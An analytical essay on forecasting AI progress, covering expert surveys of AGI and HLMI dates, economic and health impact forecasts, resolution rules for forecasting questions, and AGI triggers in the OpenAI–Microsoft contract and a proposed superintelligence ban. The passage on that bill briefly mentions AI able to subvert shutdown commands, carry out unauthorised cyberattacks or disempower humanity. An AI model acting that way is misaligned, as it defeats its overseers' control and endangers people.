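Separate forecasts of capability and impact show the link between them only indirectly, so it is better to ask people to assume the capability and forecast its effect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* did this in June and July 2026, using scenarios in which AI makes slow or rapid progress by 2030.

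Advanced economies have grown by about 2 per cent a year for two decades. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert expects them to grow by 5 per cent in 2050, a rate that would double their output every 14 years instead of every 35. The median expert also gives a one in ten chance of growth of at least 10 per cent. The forecast for developing economies is close to 6 per cent, about the same as their growth rate in the 2000s. Some panel members thought that AI and robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries, closing poorer countries' usual path out of poverty.

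An earlier study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), describes a rapid scenario in more detail. In that scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. AI systems finish years of research in months or days, outperform every freelance software engineer, and can help in any home or factory. A capability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people are today. The scenario falls short of HLMI as Grace and colleagues define it, because AI surpasses people at most tasks rather than every task, but it includes robots and has a strict cost limit.

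Assuming all this, economists forecast American growth of 3.5 per cent a year by 2050. They expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62 to 55 per cent. The expert groups attributed about half of that fall, or some 10 million jobs, to AI and the rest mostly to an ageing population. Karger and colleagues point out historical parallels for all these numbers, such as growth after the Second World War. Without an assumed scenario, economists' forecasts stayed near recent trends, although on average they gave a 61 per cent chance to moderate or rapid progress.

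Most experts who imagine something close to HLMI in 2030 do not expect explosive growth twenty years later. Erdil and Besiroglu think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not, given AI that can do nearly all human work. Their longer period explains some of the difference, but hardly all of it. Forecasters who picture the rapid scenario may also underrate what it implies. If machines matched people at most physical and cognitive work for the same money, a great many could be at work by 2050, and growth of only 3.5 per cent would require strong bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti's model has such bottlenecks, so the forecast is not unreasonable. But the growth figures alone do not show whether the experts had worked through the reasons for it or had simply stayed close to familiar numbers.

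AI researchers expect more, at least in technology. In all three surveys, the median respondent gave a 20 per cent chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80 per cent chance within thirty. Combined with a 50 per cent chance of HLMI by 2047, this implies at least a 40 per cent chance of dramatically faster progress by 2077. The typical researcher thus expects the change to follow HLMI but not quickly, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view of adoption better than it fits a sudden takeoff. Researchers and economists may mean different things by "dramatic", and new technology can take years to affect economic output.

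The panel's health forecasts also suggest that economic growth doesn't capture all of the change. The median expert expects American life expectancy to rise from 79 to 85 by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and to 95 if it is rapid. Rapid progress also lowers the expected deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 from 1.65 million to 500,000. The 16-year American gain is still less than half the gain in world life expectancy that Muehlhauser found after industrialisation. The panel expects people's satisfaction with their lives to stay almost flat however fast AI progresses.

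Whether these experts expect TAI therefore depends heavily on how its impact is defined. They gave a 35 per cent chance that AI would be at least as important as agriculture or the printing press by 2040, as measured on Silver's scale. If TAI instead requires 30 per cent economic growth, the chance would be well below one in ten in 2050, even after rapid progress. These forecasts are compatible because agriculture and the printing press did not make economies grow by even 10 per cent a year.

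### Definition or disagreement

Some comparisons hold nearly everything fixed except one thing, and they give a rough idea of where the spread in dates comes from.

| What changes | What stays the same | Effect on the date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| "Every task" becomes "all occupations" | Survey and year | 69 years later |
| People give probabilities instead of years | Survey, year and definition of HLMI | 17 years later |
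| Researchers answer in 2023 instead of 2022 | Definition of HLMI | 13 years earlier |
| Readers of a forecasting newsletter replace published researchers | Definition of HLMI | 17 years earlier |

The last row comes from a survey by the AI Digest, which recruited 421 forecasters through social media and its newsletter. Epoch AI reports that half of them expected HLMI by 2030 and 90 per cent by 2040. The same wording gave 2047 among published researchers, so the definition cannot explain the 17-year gap. Part of the gap is due to timing, since the forecasters answered about a year later than the researchers, when progress looked faster. The forecasters were also an unusual group. Most were early in their careers, and three quarters saw more than a 10 per cent chance that HLMI would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

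The institute's panel is a stronger example of the same point. Its AGI need not do any physical work, may fail at a tenth of desk tasks and may cost five times as much as a person, so it should arrive well before machines that do every task more cheaply than people. Yet the panel's overall date is in the late 2050s, almost thirty years after the newsletter readers' date for the harder milestone. The two groups must disagree by even more than these dates suggest, because the panel gave the later date for the easier milestone.

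People also disagree about events with very clear definitions. Sarma and colleagues report that in 2025 a quarter of the institute's experts gave AI about an 81 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it only 30 per cent, even though they all had the same short list of problems in mind. In every round of the survey, researchers who took their first degree in Asia have expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who took it in North America.

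Individual forecasters are also very uncertain. Assuming AGI arrives this century, the median expert on the panel placed the middle half of the probability between 2039 and 2065. That 26-year range is wider than most of the differences between groups. Even if a definition were clear and its users fully agreed, a government would still have to plan for a wide range of dates.

Forecasts of when AI will reach a given capability therefore seem to depend less on the definition than on who answers and how the question is asked. The largest effect in the table is the 69-year gap between HLMI and full automation of labour, but the two definitions require almost the same thing, so the gap hardly reflects a difference in definition. Forecasts of impact depend much more on the definition, since the same panel can consider a transformation fairly likely on one scale and very unlikely on another.

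Experts disagree about impact even when the measure is fixed. Karger and colleagues separated disagreement about how likely rapid AI progress is from disagreement about how it would affect growth. Suppose that growth without rapid progress is 2 per cent. If two economists both expect 4 per cent with it, but one gives it a 20 per cent chance and the other 60, their overall forecasts are 2.4 and 3.2 per cent. If both give it a 40 per cent chance, but one expects growth of 3 per cent and the other 10, their forecasts are 2.4 and 5.2 per cent. Most of the disagreement about long-run outcomes came from different expectations about the effects of rapid progress. Experts also disagreed more within groups, such as economists and AI company staff, than between them.

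*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey by Anthropic, compared the company's staff with American adults. Among staff, 91 per cent expected AI to be able to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of the public. More than half of staff, but 5 per cent of American workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work. But in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong.

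The two results are compatible. Anthropic's staff and the public disagree mainly about what AI will be able to do, while experts who study the economy disagree mainly about what effects those capabilities would have. Agreement about capabilities would therefore leave most of the experts' disagreement unresolved. The studies also covered different outcomes, with one about unemployment and the other about growth and related measures.

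### How recent forecasts have scored

Although forecasts of HLMI have no track record, forecasts of smaller steps towards it can be checked. The AI Digest's 421 forecasters also predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI compared the group's median answers with what happened.

| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems; an expert scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
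| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

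The forecasters did well on most of the benchmarks but badly on the two measures of AI's effect on the world. Revenue was nearly double their forecast, and public concern rose much less than they expected. The starting figure for revenue was a few months out of date, but that explains only some of the revenue error.

This record does little to support their date for HLMI. People who expected HLMI by 2030 scored only very slightly worse than those who expected it later. One reason is that people can expect the same benchmark scores but disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away. Erdil's timeline is longer because he doubts that benchmarks measure progress towards HLMI, and the accuracy of benchmark forecasts cannot show whether he is right.

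Forecasters outside that group have mostly underestimated the speed of AI progress. Todd, who sits on the institute's panel, compared forecasts with the progress of the 18 months to October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most, with AI experts somewhat closer. Leaders of AI companies had been a little too optimistic, but reading their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have given good forecasts. Todd himself had forecast faster progress than most of the panel. Three of his forecasts fell within his ranges, and the two that missed were both much too slow. He expected AI to reach 97 per cent on FrontierMath in 2030, and it had reached 94 per cent by September 2026. He gave AI a 7 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027.

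Forecasts were wrong about revenue as well as test results. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Even the *AI 2027* scenario, which most readers thought extreme, had the leading company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

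An important exception is that most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that they were right. So the record is a good reason to expect capabilities sooner than the panel does, but not yet a reason to expect any given capability to affect the economy more strongly. That asymmetry may not last, because revenue has grown so fast, and a forecast of "no visible change yet" made early in an exponential trend will be right at first but can soon become wrong. It also seems fair to discount dates forecast in 2023 or 2024 more heavily than those forecast in late 2026. Lifland and colleagues, whose forecasts are among the newest, expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and nobody can score those forecasts yet.

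### Converting one forecast into another

Turning a forecast of HLMI into a chance of TAI also takes estimates of how likely TAI is with HLMI and without it. Suppose the chance of HLMI by 2040 is 60 per cent. If it arrives by then, the chance of TAI by 2050 is 70 per cent. If it does not, the chance is 15 per cent, which covers both TAI without HLMI and HLMI that arrives in the 2040s and has a quick effect. Then

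P(TAI by 2050) = 0.60 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.15 = 0.42 + 0.06 = 0.48.

The ten years between the two dates allow time for adoption. Someone who expects adoption to take thirty years should lower the 70 per cent or choose a year later than 2050.

Changing one number at a time shows which of them matter most.

| Number changed | From | To | Chance of TAI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 48% |
| Chance of HLMI by 2040 | 60% | 20% | 26% |
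| Chance of HLMI by 2040 | 60% | 80% | 59% |
| Chance of TAI if HLMI arrives by 2040 | 70% | 30% | 24% |
| Chance of TAI if HLMI arrives by 2040 | 70% | 90% | 60% |
| Chance of TAI if it does not | 15% | 5% | 44% |
| Chance of TAI if it does not | 15% | 35% | 56% |

The chance of HLMI and the chance that HLMI brings TAI affect the result about equally. Changing the first by ten percentage points changes the result by 5.5 points, and changing the second by ten changes it by 6. The same change in the chance of TAI without HLMI changes the result by only 4 points. Surveys have focused far more on the date of HLMI than on what would follow, which is a poor division of effort by this calculation.

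The chance that HLMI brings TAI is also the number most sensitive to the definition of TAI. A forecaster who accepts Karnofsky's rough definition might reasonably say 70 per cent. If TAI means that advanced economies grow by at least 10 per cent a year in 2050, the institute's panel suggests something nearer 10 per cent. The chance of TAI without early HLMI would then have to fall as well, perhaps to 2 per cent, and the result would be

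0.60 × 0.10 + 0.40 × 0.02 = 0.068,

or about 7 per cent. Two people who agree completely about when HLMI will arrive could therefore report a 48 per cent and a 7 per cent chance of "transformative AI by 2050".

Some forecasts of TAI depend little on when HLMI arrives. Suppose someone thinks that laws and slow adoption will matter more than what the machines can do, and gives TAI by 2050 a 25 per cent chance if HLMI arrives by 2040 and a 15 per cent chance if it doesn't. Raising the chance of HLMI by 2040 from 20 to 90 per cent then raises the chance of TAI by 2050 only from 17 to 24 per cent. This person would have little reason to change plans if a new survey put HLMI a decade earlier, but good evidence that firms were adopting AI faster than expected could change those plans a great deal.

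## How anyone could tell that a threshold has been reached

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters, "Welcome to the AGI era." In an interview about the release he added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Within a week Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived". Neither man named a definition or a test, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out, so nobody could check either claim.

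Brockman may have been making a claim about history rather than saying that Astra had passed a threshold. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) interprets the remark to mean that people may one day look back on Astra as the start of a period, as they now do with the first smartphones. Such a claim can be true, but only people living later can judge it.

### Checking the claims about Astra

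The AGI Society compared Astra's published results with the many tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence, none of which is generally accepted. In Steve Wozniak's coffee test, a machine has to enter an ordinary American home and make coffee. Nils Nilsson's employment test measures the share of human jobs that machines can do acceptably, which is close to Müller and Bostrom's idea of HLMI. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage listed ten very different tasks and would treat success at eight of them as strong evidence that a system is general.

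Astra's results were uneven. It scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, but only 59.3 per cent on the professional tasks of Agents' Last Exam and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. OpenAI had also just announced a proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, a famous problem in mathematics, but a more capable internal model had found it and Astra had only helped to formalise and verify it. The AGI Society warned against crediting one system with the work of several.

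Whether a system reaches a threshold can depend on the software used to test it. In ARC-AGI-3, a system has to explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without instructions. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software that the test's organisers use for every company's models, and 99.9 per cent with an adapter that kept its reasoning from one request to the next. The lower score is closer to a measure of the model alone, while the higher one measures the model together with software that a real customer might well use. Both scores are valid, so if a forecasting question asked when AI would reach 90 per cent without specifying the software, the threshold could be judged either met or unmet on the same day. The organisers also warned that even a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI.

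Whether a system has reached a threshold can depend on the success rate required. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, Astra can work alone for about 12 hours at a 50 per cent success rate, but for only 70 minutes at 80 per cent. A threshold defined as "a full day's work" would therefore need to include a required success rate.

The AGI Society concluded that Astra's results were evidence on several proposed dimensions of general intelligence, but that nobody had directly tested Astra on others. For Turing's imitation game, for example, the Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. The evidence supports a claim of broad and rapid progress, but it does not establish that Astra is AGI.

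More testing would not have settled every dispute. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, because they could attempt almost anything, however badly. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who adopted the term AGI early, thinks a truly intelligent system would learn far more from far less text. Huxiu argues that AGI's arrival would end the disagreement, so the fact that people still disagree shows it has not arrived. But Agüera y Arcas and Bach could agree about everything Astra can do and still disagree about whether to call it AGI.

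### Rules for settling a forecast

Forecasters try to avoid such arguments with a resolution rule, which sets in advance how to decide whether an event has happened. A 2022 tournament offers a rare comparison of several rules because it used them with overlapping groups of people. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports their answers and those from a survey held just afterwards.

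| Rule | Superforecasters | All experts |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 20.5% by 2050 | 45.5% by 2050 |
| One system passes four tests | 50% by 2060 | 50% by 2046 |
| AGI exists, by a written definition (later survey) | 13% by 2070 | 25% by 2070 |
| "Transformative AI": world output in some year is 15% above its previous peak (later survey) | 3.8% by 2070 | 16% by 2070 |
| The same rule for output, without the name (later survey) | 3% by 2100 | 10% by 2100 |

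Both groups thought it more likely that Bostrom would say by 2050 that AGI existed than that AGI would exist by 2070 under the written definition. That demanding definition required either cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or a transformation as profound as such AI would bring. The comparison is rough because the later survey had many more respondents, who were not rewarded for accuracy.

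The last two rows contradict each other. Both use the same rule, so the chance by 2070 cannot be higher than the chance by 2100. Yet both groups gave a higher figure for 2070, as did the experts who specialised in AI, who gave 15 per cent for 2070 and 5 per cent for 2100. Within each group, the two questions had the same number of respondents. Respondents may just have been careless, but the name "transformative AI" seems to have made them think of something more likely than the growth figure it stood for. If so, a vague term can skew a forecast even when a precise rule is printed beside it.

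**Bundles of tests.** The tournament's bundle required a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test against determined questioners, answer questions in many fields, solve job-interview programming problems, and learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge within 100 hours of play. The forecasting website Metaculus also uses lists of requirements for its AGI questions. In October 2022, its forecasters expected the easier list to be met in 2028 and the harder one 12 years later, in 2040.

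A threshold defined by a bundle of tests is reached only when the last test is passed. If each of four tests has an 80 per cent chance of having been passed by some year, the chance that all four have been passed is 80 per cent if they are always passed together, but only 41 per cent if they are independent. Developers may also lose interest in some of the tests. A company with a model that can prove theorems has little reason to spend money on having it play an old video game, but the tournament's rule required the system to have been tested as well as built. The question could therefore stay open for years after a suitable machine existed.

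The opposite error is also possible, since a system could pass all four tests and still be unable to do most jobs. Sarma and colleagues think this error is more common. A rule that people can check has to be narrower than the idea behind it, which makes it easier to satisfy, so dates from prediction platforms are probably too early for AGI in a broader sense. In 2020, the median Metaculus forecast was about 2070, and by early 2026 it was about 2033. This change is good evidence that opinion has shifted, but weaker evidence about when machines will be able to do nearly all human work.

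A forecasting question can avoid most of these problems by naming one judge, for example by asking whether Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists. A judge can consider evidence that nobody foresaw when writing the question, and can ignore a high score that means little. But the forecast then depends on Bostrom's standards and on whether he comments, as well as on what the machines can do. He was born in 1973, so a question that runs to 2100 also needs a substitute judge.

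The Forecasting Research Institute has its panel members vote, which reduces the influence of any one person's standards. Votes are easy to misread, though, as the institute found in 2025. It had described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked its panel what percentage of members would say, at the end of 2030, that each description fitted best. The average answer for rapid progress was 23 per cent. The institute announced that experts saw a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress, but the figure was the share of members expected to choose that description.

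Readers objected that a share of votes is not a probability. A candidate whom everyone expects to win 55 per cent of the vote may be almost certain to win the election. Let *p* be the chance of rapid progress, *a* the share of members who would choose "rapid" if it happened, and *b* the share who would choose it anyway. The expected share is

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*.

If *a* is 80 per cent and *b* is 5 per cent, an expected share of 23 per cent means that *p* is 24 per cent, and the original report was nearly right. If *b* is instead 15 per cent, *p* is only 12 per cent. Both results assume that respondents averaged over possible futures. Respondents who instead named the most likely vote would have given the same answer whether they were 51 or 99 per cent sure of it.

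In December 2025 the institute corrected the report to state that the average expert expects 23 per cent of panel members to choose rapid progress. A member of the institute's staff had defended the question because asking experts to predict a vote lets the institute reward accuracy on a matter that has no official answer. The question does have that advantage, and the mistake was in the reporting.

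The panel's later question about AGI is whether a majority will agree that it exists, so the answers are probabilities. But they are probabilities of the outcome of a vote in which the forecasters themselves take part. A member who had publicly predicted AGI by 2035 would have a small incentive to agree by then that it exists.

**Economic statistics.** A rule based on economic output doesn't require anyone to judge a machine. The tournament's version compares each year with the highest output of any earlier year, so a mere recovery from a slump doesn't count. But the rule doesn't require AI to be the cause, so cheap fusion power could satisfy it too.

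It would also be met late. Suppose AI starts to lift growth from 3 per cent a year, and the growth rate doubles every three years. Growth would take seven years to reach 15 per cent, and by then the economy would be more than 50 per cent larger. Statisticians would then take some months to publish the figure and might revise it later.

### Triggers in contracts and laws

The stakes are higher when money or prison depends on whether a threshold has been reached. The best-documented case is the agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest early investor, under which Microsoft would lose commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI existed. The 2019 contract became public as evidence in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. According to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), it defined AGI in almost the words of OpenAI's charter, as "a highly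 autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes a 2023 agreement that, according to documents OpenAI gave to investors, counted AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits, the most that its earliest investors could receive. The condition concerned the ability to make the money, so the companies could have argued about profit forecasts long before anyone had earned it. For that reason it is not strictly a definition by impact, though people often cite it as one.

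In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft added a requirement that an independent panel of experts verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). Verification would have ended OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft and Microsoft's exclusive rights. It would also have ended Microsoft's access to confidential research methods, which was otherwise due to expire in 2030. The panel was a sensible addition because OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one.

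Under new terms that OpenAI (2026) published in April, the payments continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Microsoft keeps a licence, no longer exclusive, until 2032. Willison and the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) both conclude that these terms ended the AGI clause. So when Brockman welcomed the AGI era four months later, no panel had to meet and the payments were unaffected. According to Huxiu, when a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer had anything to do with the Microsoft agreement and had become more of a spiritual concept.

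The companies had other commercial reasons to rewrite their agreement, including OpenAI's wish to sell through other cloud providers. Even so, the two parties with the most money at stake in a definition of AGI tried a general description, a sum of money and a panel of experts before settling on fixed dates.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026, would attach much heavier consequences to a definition. Their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, counts a system as superintelligence if it shows, or "can easily be modified to exhibit", abilities that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. A system also counts if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing the American government. Companies that broke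 the ban could lose the right to exist, and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison.

Both are capability triggers, and the first is set lower than the word "superintelligence" suggests. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes the bill as a ban on systems that exceed human ability, but under the official summary, matching human ability is enough. The imagined office system that does 92 per cent of desk tasks better than most professionals would be superintelligent under the bill, while Morris and colleagues would class it as an Expert AGI at best, two levels below superintelligence.

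The ban would also cover systems with certain "precursor" traits, including the ability to subvert shutdown commands or carry out unauthorised cyberattacks, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. A new federal agency would supervise the removal of such abilities. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that AI already in use has these traits. If that is right, the precursor rule would apply as soon as the bill became law, so it could not serve as an early warning. The sponsors might accept that, since they also want to pause advanced AI until the agency has written its rules. Cappelletti thinks the bill is unlikely to pass in the present Congress.

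Later in the same month, an executive order directed American federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence". The order left the legal definition of AI unchanged, so the name covers even spam filters and doesn't mark a threshold of capability or impact. Anyone who now writes "superintelligence" into a contract without defining it invites a dispute, because the word could refer to software the government already runs or to machines that, under one bill, should never exist.

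| Text | What sets it off | Kind of trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft contract, 2019 | A system outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Capability |
| Microsoft agreement, 2023 | Systems are able to earn about $100 billion in profits | Capability, measured in money |
| Microsoft agreement, October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI and a panel agrees | Capability, judged by experts |
| Microsoft agreement, April 2026 | The years 2030 and 2032 | Neither |
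| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A system matches people broadly, could disempower humanity, or has a listed trait | Capability |
| "Super Intelligence" order | Nothing, since the term covers all AI | Neither |

### Acting early or acting on proof

None of these texts applies only after AI has changed the world. A law that applied only after unemployment had doubled would be easy to enforce, but it would take effect after the harm it was meant to prevent. A capability trigger can apply before the harm, but people will argue about whether a system has met it.

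It also gives companies a reason to influence the answer. A laboratory that faced closure for building a superintelligent system might avoid tests that would reveal one, or sell five specialised systems instead of a general one. The same laboratory would run every test it could find and publish the best scores if an early declaration of AGI were worth billions. The gap between 62.7 and 99.9 per cent on one benchmark suggests how much room there is to choose.

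Which kind of trigger is better depends on how much harm each mistake does. Suppose that acting too late does ten times as much harm as acting needlessly, and that acting early prevents the harm of acting late. A capability trigger is then worth having unless more than ten in eleven of its alarms are false. Preventing an engineered pandemic resembles this case. Restructuring a country's schools in response to job losses that may never happen is closer to the opposite case. If a needless response does ten times as much harm as a late one, the trigger is worth having only if fewer than one in eleven of its alarms are false.

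Similarly, Sarma and colleagues would base safety and security measures on what AI can do, because a dangerous ability can cause harm before many people use it. They would let labour and education policy respond to observed effects. They would use a third trigger, the amount of computing power used to train a system, only as a supplement. Regulators can measure computing power more easily than ability, and the October 2025 agreement used a computing limit for any AGI that Microsoft might build with OpenAI's technology. But computing power is a crude guide to what a system can do, and developers can stay just below a limit.

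### Why one threshold may not be worth forecasting

Some people would go further and stop forecasting AGI or HLMI altogether. Narayanan and Kapoor, for instance, deny that AGI is a milestone. Part of the case for stopping is practical. In war games that Sarma and colleagues describe, participants recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. A date for "AGI" misleads such people into thinking they are discussing the same event. The most dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons, might also arrive well before a system meets any general definition.

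The other part concerns values. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that intelligence is a concept like health, which both describes something and implies that it is good. Anyone who defines human-level AI has to decide which abilities are worth having, but usually presents the result as a technical matter. OpenAI's charter, for example, counts only "economically valuable" work. Under this definition, a woman's unpaid care for her father at home doesn't count, but the same care would count if she and a neighbour paid each other to look after each other's fathers.

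Physical work is another example. Morris and colleagues reject purely economic definitions because people value other things too, yet they leave physical tasks out of their levels. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find no explanation for this, since physical tasks seem no harder to test than mental ones. A threshold based on desk work may give some warning to accountants and programmers, but it gives almost none to cleaners, nurses and electricians, who outnumber them in many places. Developers can also see from such a threshold which abilities their systems need to reach it.

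Blili-Hamelin and colleagues do not think anyone could produce a definition free of values. They want the values stated openly, and they want people outside a few companies to have a say in them. Their argument is therefore strongest against treating one threshold as the natural endpoint, and weaker against a survey that clearly lists the work it leaves out.

### Several dated milestones

The usual reply is to replace the single threshold with a set of narrower ones, each with a date and a rule. Sarma and colleagues suggest two that should make planners reconsider any belief that AGI is far off. One is AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help, and the other is AI that does more than half of AI research. The first is easier to turn into a rule, which might run as follows:

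*By 31 December 2028, an AI system on public sale completes at least eight of ten software projects without human help. An outside body chooses the projects in advance, and each took a professional team at least three weeks in 2025. The system may cost no more than that team did. If nobody runs the test, the question is void.*

Most of the wording is meant to prevent failures that have already happened elsewhere. "On public sale" excludes unreleased models that outsiders cannot check, and the fixed year stops the human standard from rising as people use AI. Choosing the projects in advance makes it harder to train a model for them. The last sentence covers tests that nobody runs. The rule still leaves gaps, such as who decides that a project is complete, but any disagreement about the outcome would at least be about ten pieces of software.

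It is harder to tell when the milestone for AI research has been reached. Half of research could mean half of the hours, tasks or spending, and the companies that hold the figures have commercial reasons to keep them private. Sarma and colleagues recommend that companies agree on a standard measure now, before anyone urgently needs the answer.

Milestones can also measure abilities that benchmarks miss. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar have proposed asking an AI to turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months, which tests planning and dealing with people as well as knowledge. A more modest test would be to run a small shop for a year without losing money. Huxiu describes an AI that ran a shop in San Francisco, fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave too readily and lost $62,000 in its first four months. This result is better evidence about whether AI could take over a manager's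 job than a gain of a few points on a mathematics test.

Milestones due within a few years also let forecasters find out who was right while the answer still matters. Forecasts of a dozen such milestones would show whose judgment to trust, though only about those milestones.

Using several milestones makes the results harder to compare. Suppose one expert expects AI to complete the software projects in 2027, run the shop in 2029 and rewire an old house in 2045, while another expects these in 2029, 2031 and 2034. Neither expert's dates are earlier for all three. To judge which expert expects advanced AI sooner, a reader would have to decide how much each milestone matters, which again means deciding which work counts.

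Replacing milestones also makes forecasts harder to compare over time. Researchers know that the expected date of HLMI moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023 only because the survey team asked the same question in both years. Milestones become obsolete much sooner than that question. Sarma and colleagues note that models often reach the ceiling of leading benchmarks within two years, and a question about the hardest tier of FrontierMath is already useless for forecasting.

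Survey teams that change their questions can keep some comparability by asking the old and new ones together for at least one round, as Zhang and colleagues did with the 2016 wording of HLMI. This makes surveys longer, and tired respondents give worse answers. But the old question takes little time to ask, and even if it is vague, it can reveal how answers have changed over ten years, which a new milestone can't do until it has been asked about for as long.
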